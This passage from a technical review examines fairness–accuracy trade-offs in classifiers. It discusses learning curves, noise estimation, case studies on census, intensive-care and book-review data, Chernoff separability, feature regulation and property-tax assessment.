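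Mittelstadt and colleagues, who otherwise oppose levelling down, take this argument seriously. They cite Benton County, Oregon, which temporarily stopped issuing any marriage licences during the dispute over same-sex marriage to hasten equal treatment. Developers could similarly withhold the accurate version of a model until it worked acceptably for everyone. The company would lose business from the better-served group, which is often its largest market.

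But they doubt that ordinary fairness methods have this effect. Levelling down is usually an unnoticed by-product of optimisation, and reports often give only the gap, so readers can't see who was made worse off. The pressure also works only if the organisation bears the loss and can do something about it. A hospital's patients would suffer most of the harm from worse diagnoses, and the hospital might have no better test to buy.

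### Deciding without new data

Chen and colleagues think a trade-off between accuracy and fairness might be justified when someone can't collect more data and the model is close to optimal. What to do then depends on what fairness is supposed to achieve.

To equalize total error, the employer has to make more mistakes about group A. Under minimax fairness with Martinez and colleagues' condition, it follows the test and accepts the gap. With a minimum true positive rate of 90%, it hires more of the suited people from group B, but also many more unsuited ones. Pfohl and colleagues' approach would have the employer find out what explains the gap before treating it as evidence of unfairness, but it doesn't determine which of these rules to use.

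For a hospital, equal total error is the hardest of these goals to defend, because it makes some patients' care worse and no patient's care better. A minimum detection rate at least helps the worse-served group, and doctors can judge how many false alarms that is worth. The case for equality is stronger where jobs or loans are limited, because those that one group loses can go to the other. In either case, a decision-maker who accepts a gap can maintain some pressure to narrow it by publishing each group's error rates, so that the people with worse predictions know about them.

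## How can one tell which cause is at work in real data?

Each group's error rates can show a gap but not whether variance, bias or noise causes it, and the remedy depends on the cause. All three are hard to measure because their definitions refer to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which nobody knows, and to every training set a learner might have received, while most organisations have only one training set.

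Variance is the easiest to estimate. An analyst can train the same kind of model many times on random subsets of the data, or on bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random with replacement. The variance is how much the resulting models disagree about the same people. This takes computing time but no new data.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve for each group:

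γ̄ₐ(nₐ) = αₐ nₐ^(−βₐ) + δₐ

Here nₐ is the number of training examples from group a. The first term shrinks as nₐ grows, at a rate that depends on βₐ. The error that would remain with unlimited data is δₐ. To fit the curves, Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained models on random subsets of different sizes, tested them on at least a fifth of the data, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

If the fitted curves converge, more examples should narrow the gap. If they don't, the remaining gap is a difference in δₐ, which combines noise with any bias that more data wouldn't remove. A flat curve therefore doesn't show whether to measure new features or try a more flexible model.

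The value of δₐ is also hard to estimate. The two invented curves below have very different limits, but they stay within about 0.002 of each other between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Sampling error could easily hide a difference that small.

| Training examples (n) | Error = 0.12 + n^(−0.4) | Error = 0.08 + 0.41 n^(−0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 3,000 | 0.161 | 0.163 |
| 10,000 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
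| 1,000,000 | 0.124 | 0.106 |
| Unlimited | 0.120 | 0.080 |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation in which they knew the true noise. They invented two groups with a single feature and trained decision trees, random forests and ridge regressions on between 32 and about 131,000 examples. The true noise was 0.0003 in one group and 0.007 in the other. They then extrapolated the curves from several sample sizes to show how difficult it is to recover such values, because at practical sample sizes the shrinking term is usually much larger than δₐ. (The formula printed in the paper would give noise of 3 and 73. The reported values fit if the random term has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1.)

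Two such curves can also cross more than once. The paper's appendix gives the example of 100/n² + 1 and 50/n, which cross at about n = 2 and again at about n = 48. A narrowing gap could therefore close and then reopen with the other group worse off.

Real learning curves don't always have this shape, either. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for classification, documents some curves on which error rises with more data and others without the usual diminishing returns. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried fitting power laws to individual groups' losses in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, but switched to straight lines because small changes in the data altered the fits too much.

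### Estimating noise

Noise depends on η, which is rarely observable directly. When there are many features, hardly any two people match on all of them, so most combinations appear with only one outcome. The same data could come from coin flips, in which case the noise is 0.5, or from a rule that determines every outcome exactly from the features but is too intricate to detect in the sample, in which case the noise is zero. Chen and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that, without assumptions about the data distribution, no estimate of the noise is guaranteed to approach the true value at any particular rate.

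Nearest-neighbour methods assume that people with similar features have a similar η. If two people have the same η, their outcomes differ with probability 2η(1 − η), which is between the noise at that point and twice the noise. For example, if 20% of people have a different outcome from their nearest neighbour, the noise is between 0.10 and 0.20. But with limited data and many features, the nearest neighbour may not be very similar.

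Another approach estimates the noise from soft labels (estimates of η). Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, show that even perfectly calibrated soft labels can give a badly wrong estimate. For example, 60% of applicants in the lender's group 0 repay, so a soft label of 0.6 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. It implies noise of 0.40, but the true figure is 0.12. Ushio et al. also prove that isotonic calibration, which adjusts the labels without changing their order, gives a consistent estimate under weaker assumptions than earlier work needed.

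### Predicting income

The first of the 2018 paper's three case studies used the Adult census data, with 32,561 people and 105 features. The gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. A random forest trained on 80% of the data already had gaps of about 0.06 and 0.08, so more records of the same kind would apparently do little to narrow them.

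Chen and colleagues then used three methods to estimate how much of the total error came from noise. Two are based on the distance between the features of high and low earners.

| Method | Noise, men | Noise, women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10–0.19 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001–0.040 | 0.001–0.027 |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |

Chen, Johansson and Sontag point out that the nearest-neighbour ranges for men and women don't overlap, which suggests that noise contributes substantially to the gap. But the methods give inconsistent bounds, since men's noise can't be both at least 0.10 and at most 0.040. All three methods give men the higher upper bound, though this may partly reflect base rates. A rule that predicts a low income for everyone is wrong for about 30% of men and only about 10% of women, so women's noise can't exceed about 0.10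 whatever the features are.

These estimates also concern total error, where men are worse off. They don't explain why the model misses more of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men. To investigate that, Chen and colleagues looked for clusters of people in which the gap was unusually large. For each cluster c they compared ρ₀(c) and ρ₁(c), the two groups' error rates within it. They used simple clusters based on one feature at a time, such as occupation:

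| Occupation | False negative rate, women | False negative rate, men |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and managers (12% of people) | 0.412 | 0.157 |
| Everyone else | 0.543 | 0.461 |

Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help. Another possibility is that a smaller share of female managers earn over $50,000. More of the well-paid women would then have an η below 1/2, and the model would miss them even if the features were equally informative about both sexes. We can't distinguish these explanations from the false negative rates alone.

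### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The second case study used notes written during the first 48 hours of intensive care for 25,879 adult patients at a Boston hospital. The model was a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words. Its AUC was 0.81, so 81% of the time it gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived.

The model's errors differed significantly among the five ethnic groups, but group size didn't explain the pattern. White patients made up 71% of the sample, yet Hispanic patients, at 3%, had the lowest error. Patients in the "Other" category had the highest error and the highest death rate, 18.4%.

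To form clusters, Chen and colleagues used a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together and treats each patient's notes as a mixture of these topics. They then calculated each group's error rate for each of 50 topics, giving more weight to patients whose notes contained more of the topic. Three of the topics show how much the gaps varied:

| Topic | Hispanic | Asian | Black | White | Other |
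|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 12.3% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 18.5% | 30.2% |
| Arteries and aneurysms | 3.8% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| Pacemakers | 8.3% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 13.8% |

The highest and lowest error rates were 17.9 points apart for cancer but only 5.6 points apart for pacemakers.

For cancer patients, the learning curves suggested that more notes would not necessarily reduce the error. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories instead. This recommendation assumes the remaining error is noise, but a flat curve can't rule out that a logistic regression on word counts is also too simple for the task.

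The figures for small groups are also uncertain. A 20% test set would include about 166 Hispanic patients, of whom about 17 died, and only some of them had cancer. Averaging over 50 random splits doesn't add any patients.

More recent work searches for badly served groups without starting from categories such as sex or ethnicity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports larger gaps between groups found this way than between groups defined by recorded attributes. In a test on detecting enlarged hearts, accuracy in the discovered groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, partly because the condition was much more common in some of them. In the only group with a significant difference in AUC, the model caught 98% of the patients with the condition but correctly cleared fewer than 2% of those without it.

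### Predicting book ratings

The third case study used 13,244 book reviews, of which 18% were about books by women. A random forest had a squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The estimated noise was almost zero for both, so Chen and colleagues attributed the gap to bias and variance. But if the noise were that low, unlimited data could bring the typical error down to about 0.04 stars, which is hard to believe because readers who write similar reviews can give different ratings.

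They then fixed the number of training reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to all 1,939. The error for women's books fell until it was well below the error for men's. Using more words from the reviews as features reduced the overall error but not the gap.

This supports collecting more reviews of women's books. But at the last step, the error for women's books was also far below the random forest's, which extra samples can't explain because both models were trained on about the same number of those reviews. Chen and colleagues had switched to a linear regression and left out more than three-quarters of the reviews of men's books, so the type of model or the balance between the groups must have mattered too.

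None of the case studies tests the advice to measure additional variables. Chen and colleagues recommended finer job categories and laboratory results where they suspected noise, but they didn't collect either.

### Is the task harder for one group?

Petersen and colleagues turned this kind of diagnosis into a guide for medical researchers, summarised here:

| Cause | Effect | How to check | What might help |
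|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels or unrepresentative samples | Bias, misleading error rates | Consult experts, obtain better labels | Another outcome, methods that allow for faulty labels |
| Features relate to the outcome differently in each group | Bias | Balance the groups, train separate models | Separate models, more features |
| Model too simple | Bias | Balance the groups, try a more flexible model | A more flexible model |
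| Few examples from one group, very flexible model | Variance | Uncertainty estimates, group learning curves | More samples, a simpler model |
| Harder task in one group | Noise | Uncertainty estimates, group learning curves | New features, a different task |

They warn that none of these checks comes with a guarantee. Several causes also share a check, so one result rarely settles the matter.

Chest X-rays show how easy it is to misidentify the cause. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) led Petersen and colleagues to suggest that breast tissue makes some diseases harder to detect in women's X-rays.

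Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, tested this explanation on two large public datasets, NIH and CheXpert. They cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. For collapsed lungs, models did better on men in the NIH data and better on women in CheXpert, whatever the share of women in the training data. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever dataset the models were trained on.

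Anatomy should have similar effects in both datasets, so Weng and colleagues conclude that something specific to each dataset is the main cause. They suggest label errors, differences in recording quality and confounding factors as possible causes. Poor recordings would still count as noise in the 2018 paper's sense, and better images might remove it. Label errors would need a different remedy. The 2024 review *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* presents both the anatomical explanation and this challenge to it.

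In an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease using brain scans, Petersen and colleagues were surprised to find that replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved predictions for both sexes. They suggest that this can happen when the scans relate to the disease in the same way in both groups but are noisier in one, because examples from the less noisy group are then more useful for learning to predict the disease in both.

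### Gaps that come from one training set

Before looking for the cause of a gap, an analyst should check that it isn't due to chance in one training set. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on bootstrap samples of each dataset and repeated this for ten train-test splits. Individual models had very different error rates for each group, but most gaps between groups were small when averaged across models. On COMPAS, for instance, the average false positive rate was 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported on standard datasets comes from judging only a handful of models.

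Variance can be high without differing between groups. On COMPAS, predictions were about equally unstable for both groups. This makes the gap in any single model unreliable, but doesn't necessarily create a gap on average. Stability was generally nearly equal between groups, but Adult was one of two exceptions. Its predictions were less stable for men, and the average gap in false negative rates was 6.3 points.

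The error rates in different papers may not be directly comparable, however. Cooper and colleagues report false negative rates on Adult of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, while Chen and colleagues found 39% and 45%. The lower figures appear to be shares of everyone in the group, not just of high earners. About 31% of men and 11% of women in the data are high earners, and dividing by those shares gives roughly 37% and 47%, so the rate is again higher for women. If Cooper and colleagues calculated their other rates in the same way, the gaps they report on other datasets would also be smaller than under the usual definition.

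Their remedy is to combine the models' votes and make no prediction for people on whom the models disagree too much. On Adult, the error among these people was close to 40%, compared with 17% overall for ordinary random forests. Setting them aside reduces error without new data, but someone still has to decide their cases.

### When more data makes things worse

Chen and colleagues assumed that new samples would come from the same distribution as the old ones. That assumption may fail when a hospital has used all its own records and has to get more data from elsewhere. Irene Chen later studied this case.

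Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. To choose which hospitals' records to add, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated the hospitals as similar if it did this poorly. At hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

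The effects on fairness were less predictable. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443, but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples are the reason. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients and 3 Asian patients among more than 2,500, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients and perhaps no Asian patients.

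In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested several ways of choosing data to help a given ethnic group. They started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added up to 1,000 from another. None of three measures reliably predicted whether accuracy for the group would improve: its share of the added data, the number of its members in that data, or the similarity between the two hospitals' patients from that group. At one hospital, every added source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly all of them reduced it for patients in the "Other" category.

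The choice of source mattered a great deal. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst sources:

| Source added | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

The best source is only known in hindsight, so a hospital couldn't count on the top row. Tan and colleagues propose choosing sources that bring the share of a group's patients whom the model predicts will die closer to the share who actually die. Changes in this discrepancy correlated with changes in accuracy, but partly because both are calculated from the same errors. The discrepancy is the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, divided by the number of patients, and the error rate is their sum divided by the same number.

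### Predicting whether more samples will help

Alloula and colleagues asked why some groups benefit from greater representation in training data and others don't. They kept the total amount of data fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%, using X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without images from that source.

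Neither a group's initial share of the data nor its initial performance consistently predicted how much it would benefit. The difference between a pretrained model's internal representations of the groups was a better predictor. If the representations overlap, the model can learn about one group from examples of the other. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for models in which further training changes only the last layer. An organisation could check for overlap before paying for data, though the experiments replaced one group's examples with another's rather than enlarging the dataset.

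Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, offer a more direct guide called AEquity, which uses less than a tenth of the data to estimate how hard each group's examples are to learn, separately and together. The results indicate whether to collect balanced data or data mainly from one group.

On nine chest X-ray findings, following this guidance reduced the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%. These percentages can mislead, since the 96.5% reduction was for enlarged hearts, where the initial gap was only 1.9 points. For lung consolidation, the gap shrank by 29%, but the AUC fell for both groups, from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. Gulamali and colleagues also acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify the underlying cause of a gap.

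## Does measuring more features reduce unfairness without losing accuracy?

Chen and colleagues recommend measuring new features when a gap in error between groups comes from noise, because more examples can't reduce noise. A useful feature lowers the error of even the best possible classifier, whereas more examples only bring a trained model closer to that classifier.

Measuring more features can't lower the best attainable accuracy, but it can widen the gap between groups, depending on whose outcomes the new features help to predict.

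### Which features reduce error

A classifier can always ignore a new feature, so having one can't raise the lowest attainable error. A feature lowers that error only if it changes someone's prediction. Suppose 70% of the people with a certain credit record will repay. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 30%. A new feature divides these people into smaller sets, each with its own η, and the average of these values is still 0.7. If η is above 1/2 in every set, the lender still approves everyone and is still wrong about 30%. But if a fifth of the people have an η of 0.2, the lender refuses them. The error then falls by 0.2 × |2 × 0.2 − 1| = 0.12, from 30% to 18%, according to the identity in Rigollet and Weed's notes.

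Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, call a new feature decision-relevant for a group if the group contains two people who differ only in that feature, one of whom the decision-maker should clearly accept and the other clearly refuse.

This reasoning applies to each group separately if the classifier can use group membership. If it can't, a new feature can make predictions for one group less accurate. Suppose half the applicants in each of two equally large groups are suited to a job and the employer knows nothing else about them, so it is wrong about half of each group. A new test is right about 90% of group A and 30% of group B. That is 60% of all applicants, so an employer that can't see group membership follows the test. Group A's error falls from 50% to 10%, but group B's rises to 70%. An employer that could see group membership would, for group B, do the opposite of what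 the test indicates and be wrong about 30% of that group.

Liang and colleagues suggest frequent changes of address as a possible example of such a feature. Richer borrowers may move for new opportunities, while poorer ones may move because they are evicted. The risk matters for the 2018 paper's advice because Chen and colleagues left the protected attribute out of the classifiers in their experiments.

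### Separability

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, argue that the trade-off arises because the features separate positive from negative outcomes less well in one group. They suspect that historical differences in opportunity and representation have made the measurements noisier for that group. They define a group's separability as its Chernoff information, a quantity from information theory:

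C = −min log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u, with the minimum over u between 0 and 1

P₀ is the distribution of the features among the group's members with negative outcomes, and P₁ is the distribution among those with positive outcomes. If the two distributions are identical, the features are useless and C is 0. The less they overlap, the larger C is. With n independent measurements of the same kind, the error of the best classifier would shrink roughly like e^(−nC) as n grows.

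Their Theorem 1 assumes that half of each group has a positive outcome and that each group can have its own classifier. If C is the same in both groups, the most accurate classifiers also satisfy equal opportunity. If C is lower in one group, they don't, and any pair that does must lose accuracy for at least one group. This closely resembles Proposition 1, except that the groups differ in separability instead of noise.

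However, Dutta and colleagues measure both accuracy and fairness by the exponents in upper bounds on error rates, not by the error rates themselves. Equal separability therefore doesn't guarantee equal error rates. For example, a test that is right about 90% of people and a test that settles 40% of cases with certainty but reveals nothing about the rest both have a Chernoff information of 0.51. Yet the lowest possible error is 10% with the first test and 30% with the second. Dutta and colleagues exclude tests that are ever certain, but a test that is almost certain gives nearly the same numbers.

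By Theorem 3, adding a feature X′ for one group raises that group's separability exactly when X′ and the outcome are not independent given the existing features. In other words, X′ must add information about the outcome that the existing features don't contain. A feature calculated from existing ones, such as the ratio of two known amounts, adds no such information.

### An example with exam scores

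Dutta and colleagues illustrate their results with exam scores that follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. People with positive outcomes average 4 in both groups. People with negative outcomes average 0 in the better-served group and 1 in the other, so positive and negative scores overlap more in the second group. The paper gives only exponents for this example, but the error rates are easy to calculate.

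The most accurate cut-off for each group is halfway between its two averages, which is 2 for the better-served group and 2.5 for the other (the paper prints 1.5). The error rates are 2.3% and 6.7% respectively, and within each group the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

People with positive outcomes have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so any shared cut-off satisfies equal opportunity. A shared cut-off of 2.5 keeps the worse-served group's error at 6.7% but raises the other group's from 2.3% to 3.7%. A shared cut-off of 2 keeps the better-served group's error at 2.3% but raises the worse-served group's from 6.7% to 9.1%, because its false positive rate rises from 6.7% to 15.9%, which more than offsets the fall in its false negative rate from 6.7% to 2.3%.

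Now suppose someone measures a further feature for the worse-served group. It averages 1 for negatives and 2 for positives, with the same spread as the exam score and no correlation with it among people with the same outcome. The group's results improve on every measure:

| Worse-served group | Exam score only | With the new feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Error with false negatives held at 2.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
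| False positives with false negatives held at 2.3% | 15.9% | 12.3% |

The new feature reduces the group's error. It also reduces the error that requiring equal opportunity adds for that group, from 2.4 percentage points to 1.6. The gap in error between the groups shrinks from 4.4 points to 3.4.

### Information that changes no decision

The new feature in that example is a poor predictor that would be wrong for 31% of people if used alone, but adding it removes a seventh of the worse-served group's errors. In the earlier example with two groups of job applicants, where a test is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, adding a similarly weak feature removes none of group B's errors.

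Suppose the employer gives group B another test that is also right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the original test's. If an applicant's two results match, the employer should follow them. If they differ, they cancel out and leave an even chance that the applicant is suited. The employer can therefore do no better than follow the original test alone, and group B's error stays at 30%. But group B's Chernoff information doubles, from 0.087 to 0.174, as Theorem 3 leads us to expect, so greater separability doesn't always mean fewer mistakes.

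The two examples differ because exam scores produce borderline cases. A score of 2.4 is so close to the cut-off that even weak evidence can change the decision. With only a pass or fail, nobody is that close, so weak evidence has to accumulate before it changes a decision.

The extra test does allow equal opportunity without any loss of accuracy, though. Of the 200 suited applicants in group B, 98 pass both tests, 84 pass one and 18 pass neither. For the 200 unsuited applicants, the numbers are 18, 84 and 98. The employer expects the same number of mistakes whether it hires or refuses the 168 people who passed exactly one test. If it hires all but four of them, chosen at random, it hires about 180 of the 200 suited people in group B, the same as in group A. The overall error stays at 20%, whereas equal opportunity raised it to at least 24% with only the original test. However, the employer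 now hires 100 unsuited people from group B instead of 60.

Adding a third test that is also 70% accurate finally lowers group B's error. If the employer follows the majority of the three results, it misjudges 21.6% of the group. Among those who passed the original test, 21% fail both of the others, and only 30% of these people are suited. Refusing them therefore reduces mistakes, as does accepting people who failed the original test but passed the other two.

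The employer could give the two extra tests to everyone without widening the gap. In group A, someone who passes the original test has odds of nine to one of being suited. Failing both extra tests divides those odds by about 5.4, which leaves them above even, so the extra tests would change no decisions in group A and its error would stay at 10%. When one group already has good information, weak additional evidence tends to help the other group more. But closing the gap can take a lot of such evidence. Group B would need nine 70% tests to bring its error just below 10%.

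### How accuracy and the gap can rise together

If the employer instead buys a test that is right for 99% of group A and reveals nothing about group B, group A's error falls to 1% and group B's stays at 30%. The table compares the options.

| Tests | Error, group A | Error, group B | Overall error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20 |
| One extra 70% test | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20 |
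| Two extra 70% tests | 10% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 11.6 |
| 99% test, uninformative in group B | 1% | 30% | 15.5% | 29 |

The last two options reduce the overall error by almost the same amount, but one nearly halves the gap and the other makes it much larger. No one in group B is worse off in absolute terms after the employer buys the 99% test. Whether the larger gap matters depends on the arguments about levelling down.

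The two options also have opposite effects on how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness. If the law requires equal total error, the employer's overall accuracy can't exceed its accuracy for group B. The 99% test brings no benefit under that law because the overall error has to stay at 30%, and requiring equal error now lowers accuracy by 14.5 points instead of 10. The two extra 70% tests lower the overall error under the same law from 30% to 21.6%. Hardt and colleagues argued that their criteria reward decision-makers for collecting better features, but a requirement of equal total error rewards them only for features that improve predictions for the group with the higher error.

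### Who controls the information?

Liang and colleagues study the case where the person who cares about fairness isn't the person who makes the predictions. A regulator decides what information a decision-maker may see, and the decision-maker then uses it to be as accurate as possible. The regulator can ban a feature, add random noise to it or make it coarser. They give a real example of coarsening from 1997, when administrators at the University of California, Berkeley showed the law school only ranges for applicants' test scores, to influence admissions.

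In their simplest example, half of each of two groups, Red and Blue, has a positive outcome. Without any features, the decision-maker misclassifies half of each group. A new feature predicts perfectly for the Red group and correctly for 60% of the Blue group. With it, the Red group's error falls to 0 and the Blue group's to 40%, so the gap in error rates grows from 0 to 40 percentage points. Blurring the feature for everyone reduces the gap but makes predictions worse for both groups. A regulator who cares only about the gap would therefore ban the feature.

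The regulator has a better option than a ban if it can treat the groups differently. It can pass on the feature unchanged for the Blue group and add noise to it for the Red group until the Red group's error rises to 40%, the same as the Blue group's. This closes the gap and gives both groups better predictions than a ban would. It is still levelling down compared with full use of the feature, since the Red group could have had no errors.

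Liang and colleagues prove a general version. They consider every regulator who prefers fewer errors for both groups and a smaller gap, whatever weight it gives to each aim. Suppose the regulator can use group membership and even the best predictions serve one group worse. Banning a feature leaves every such regulator worse off if and only if the feature is decision-relevant for the worse-served group. For example, every such regulator would want the employer to have some access to the two extra 70% tests, but at least one kind of regulator would lose nothing from a ban on the 99% test.

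Liang and colleagues apply this to university admissions in the United States. If a university may consider an applicant's group, no regulator of this kind has a reason to ban entrance tests, because the tests improve some decisions about every group studied. A regulator who cares enough about equality might want to ban them if the university may not consider group. Liang and colleagues predicted that some universities would have more reason to drop the tests if the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, as it did in June 2023.

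### Fewer features can also be unfair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue the opposite, that leaving features out harms disadvantaged people. In their model, an institution admits a fixed share of applicants. Productivity depends only on an applicant's features, not their group, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high productivity. A simple rule ignores some features and gives all applicants who match on the rest their average score.

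They prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that does at least as well at every admission rate, and strictly better at some rate, on both the average productivity of the people admitted and the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. In their example, a college stops reading admissions essays, and disadvantaged students who write excellent essays lose their chance to show it.

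The proof guarantees that a better rule exists, but an institution that wants accuracy may not choose it. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own example, with numbers filled in, 500 applicants from each group compete for 370 places. Only people with both of two qualifications are highly productive. In the advantaged group, 90% have the first and, independently, 80% have the second. In the disadvantaged group, the shares are 10% and about 20%.

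| Rule | Highly productive people admitted | Admitted from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only the more unequal qualification | 273.8 | 37 |
| Consider both qualifications | 370 | 10 |
| Admit disadvantaged people with both, then consider only the more unequal one | 274.5 | 39.4 |

The last row is the kind of rule Kleinberg and Mullainathan use to show that the simple rule in the first row isn't the best available. It improves both measures only slightly, and the institution has to use group membership to apply it. Considering both qualifications makes the institution far more accurate and reduces the number of people admitted from the disadvantaged group from 37 to 10.

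Whether that is unfair depends on the measure of fairness. An institution that considers both qualifications admits all the highly productive people in both groups and nobody else. It therefore has no error gap, but it violates demographic parity.

Their other main result supports measuring more features, because missing features can create a reason to discriminate that more information would remove. Suppose an institution sees only each applicant's group and the more unequal of two qualifications. Among people who have that qualification, 80% of the advantaged group and about 20% of the disadvantaged group also have the other one. An institution that wants productive people would therefore favour the advantaged group. Once it can see both qualifications, knowing an applicant's group no longer helps it predict productivity.

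These models assume that everyone can supply the new feature. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) don't make that assumption in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*. They find that dropping a test can increase disparities, because a university then knows less about applicants, especially those from nontraditional backgrounds. But requiring the test excludes people who can't take it. In simulations fitted to data, dropping the test improved every measure in some cases and worsened every measure in others.

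Poor access can quickly cancel the benefit of the two extra 70% tests. If everyone takes them, group B's false negative rate falls from 30% to 21.6%. But if 11% of the suited people in group B can't take them, and the employer refuses anyone who hasn't, the rate goes back up to about 30%.

### When one group's data are incomplete

Wang and colleagues tested how information affects the fairness–accuracy frontier by erasing some of the data. They used the Adult census data, with women and men as the groups, and the COMPAS data, with Black and white defendants. They erased each feature value with a probability of 10% for men and white defendants, and 10%, then 50%, then 70% for women and Black defendants. They filled each blank with the feature's most common value and estimated the frontier again.

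The frontier fell as the data became more unequal. With less information about one group, the best classifier predicts that group less accurately, and limiting the gap between the groups then restricts accuracy for the other group too. An existing fairness method also became less accurate at each level of fairness. Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods can still reduce disparities in such data, but only by giving up a lot of accuracy.

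This is close to a classification test of the 2018 paper's advice, except that it removes information instead of adding it, and the result fits the theory. But erasing values at random is different from measuring something new. In real records, a value's absence may be informative, for example if a doctor ordered no test because the patient seemed well. Filling every blank with the most common value also hides which values were missing, so part of the fall could come from this crude repair. The experiment also removed information mainly from one group, so it couldn't show what happens when a new feature helps the better-served group more.

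### Property taxes

The largest body of evidence on adding features comes from American property taxes. Counties are supposed to tax homes in proportion to their market value, so assessors have to predict what each home would sell for. But they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. This makes the tax regressive, because owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value.

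Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million property sales in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. For each county with enough data, they trained two models to predict sale prices and tested them on the most recent year. The sparse model used the date of sale and three characteristics of the property, typically ones such as floor area and year of construction. The rich model added between one and 12 more characteristics.

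Accuracy and regressivity both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties. In 907 of these, the rich model was both more accurate and less regressive. Smith and colleagues think the single exception may be a false positive. In the other 1,151 counties, at least one of the two measures did not change significantly, so small trade-offs could have gone undetected.

They then tried adding public census data about each neighbourhood, such as incomes, education and unemployment, which many counties could do cheaply. This time they compared the results with those of a model based on the county's existing assessments. They left out the 17 states that cap annual increases in assessed values. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and 229 of these improved on both. The other nine, including Washington, DC and Queens County in New York, had a trade-off.

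Adding census data lowered assessments on average in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, and raised them elsewhere. Accuracy improved in both kinds of neighbourhood, by a slightly larger percentage in predominantly Black ones. Smith and colleagues had no data on individuals, so they warn that the homeowners who gained may not themselves be Black.

### Why the tax results are so consistent

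An assessor with little information keeps predictions close to the average, as the employers in Phelps's model did. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a home's price and is right on average at each level of its predictions. Then its predictions rise only R² times as fast as log prices, where R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the features explain. If R² is 0.6, a home worth 10% more gets an assessment only about 6% higher. If new features raise R² to 0.8, that difference grows to about 8%. For such a model, average squared error and regressivity both depend on R² alone, so any feature that reduces one also reduces the other.

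Smith and colleagues give a formula that covers other models too. If two models have the same average error, the change in fairness is proportional to

(change in the variance of the predictions) − (change in mean squared error)

A new model can therefore be both more accurate and more regressive if its predictions vary much less than the old model's. Useful features normally make predictions vary more, because they let an assessor distinguish between homes that used to look alike. The consistency across counties partly results from how the study measures fairness. The link isn't exact, because the main results use percentage errors and a different measure of regressivity, but the findings also held under the study's other measures.

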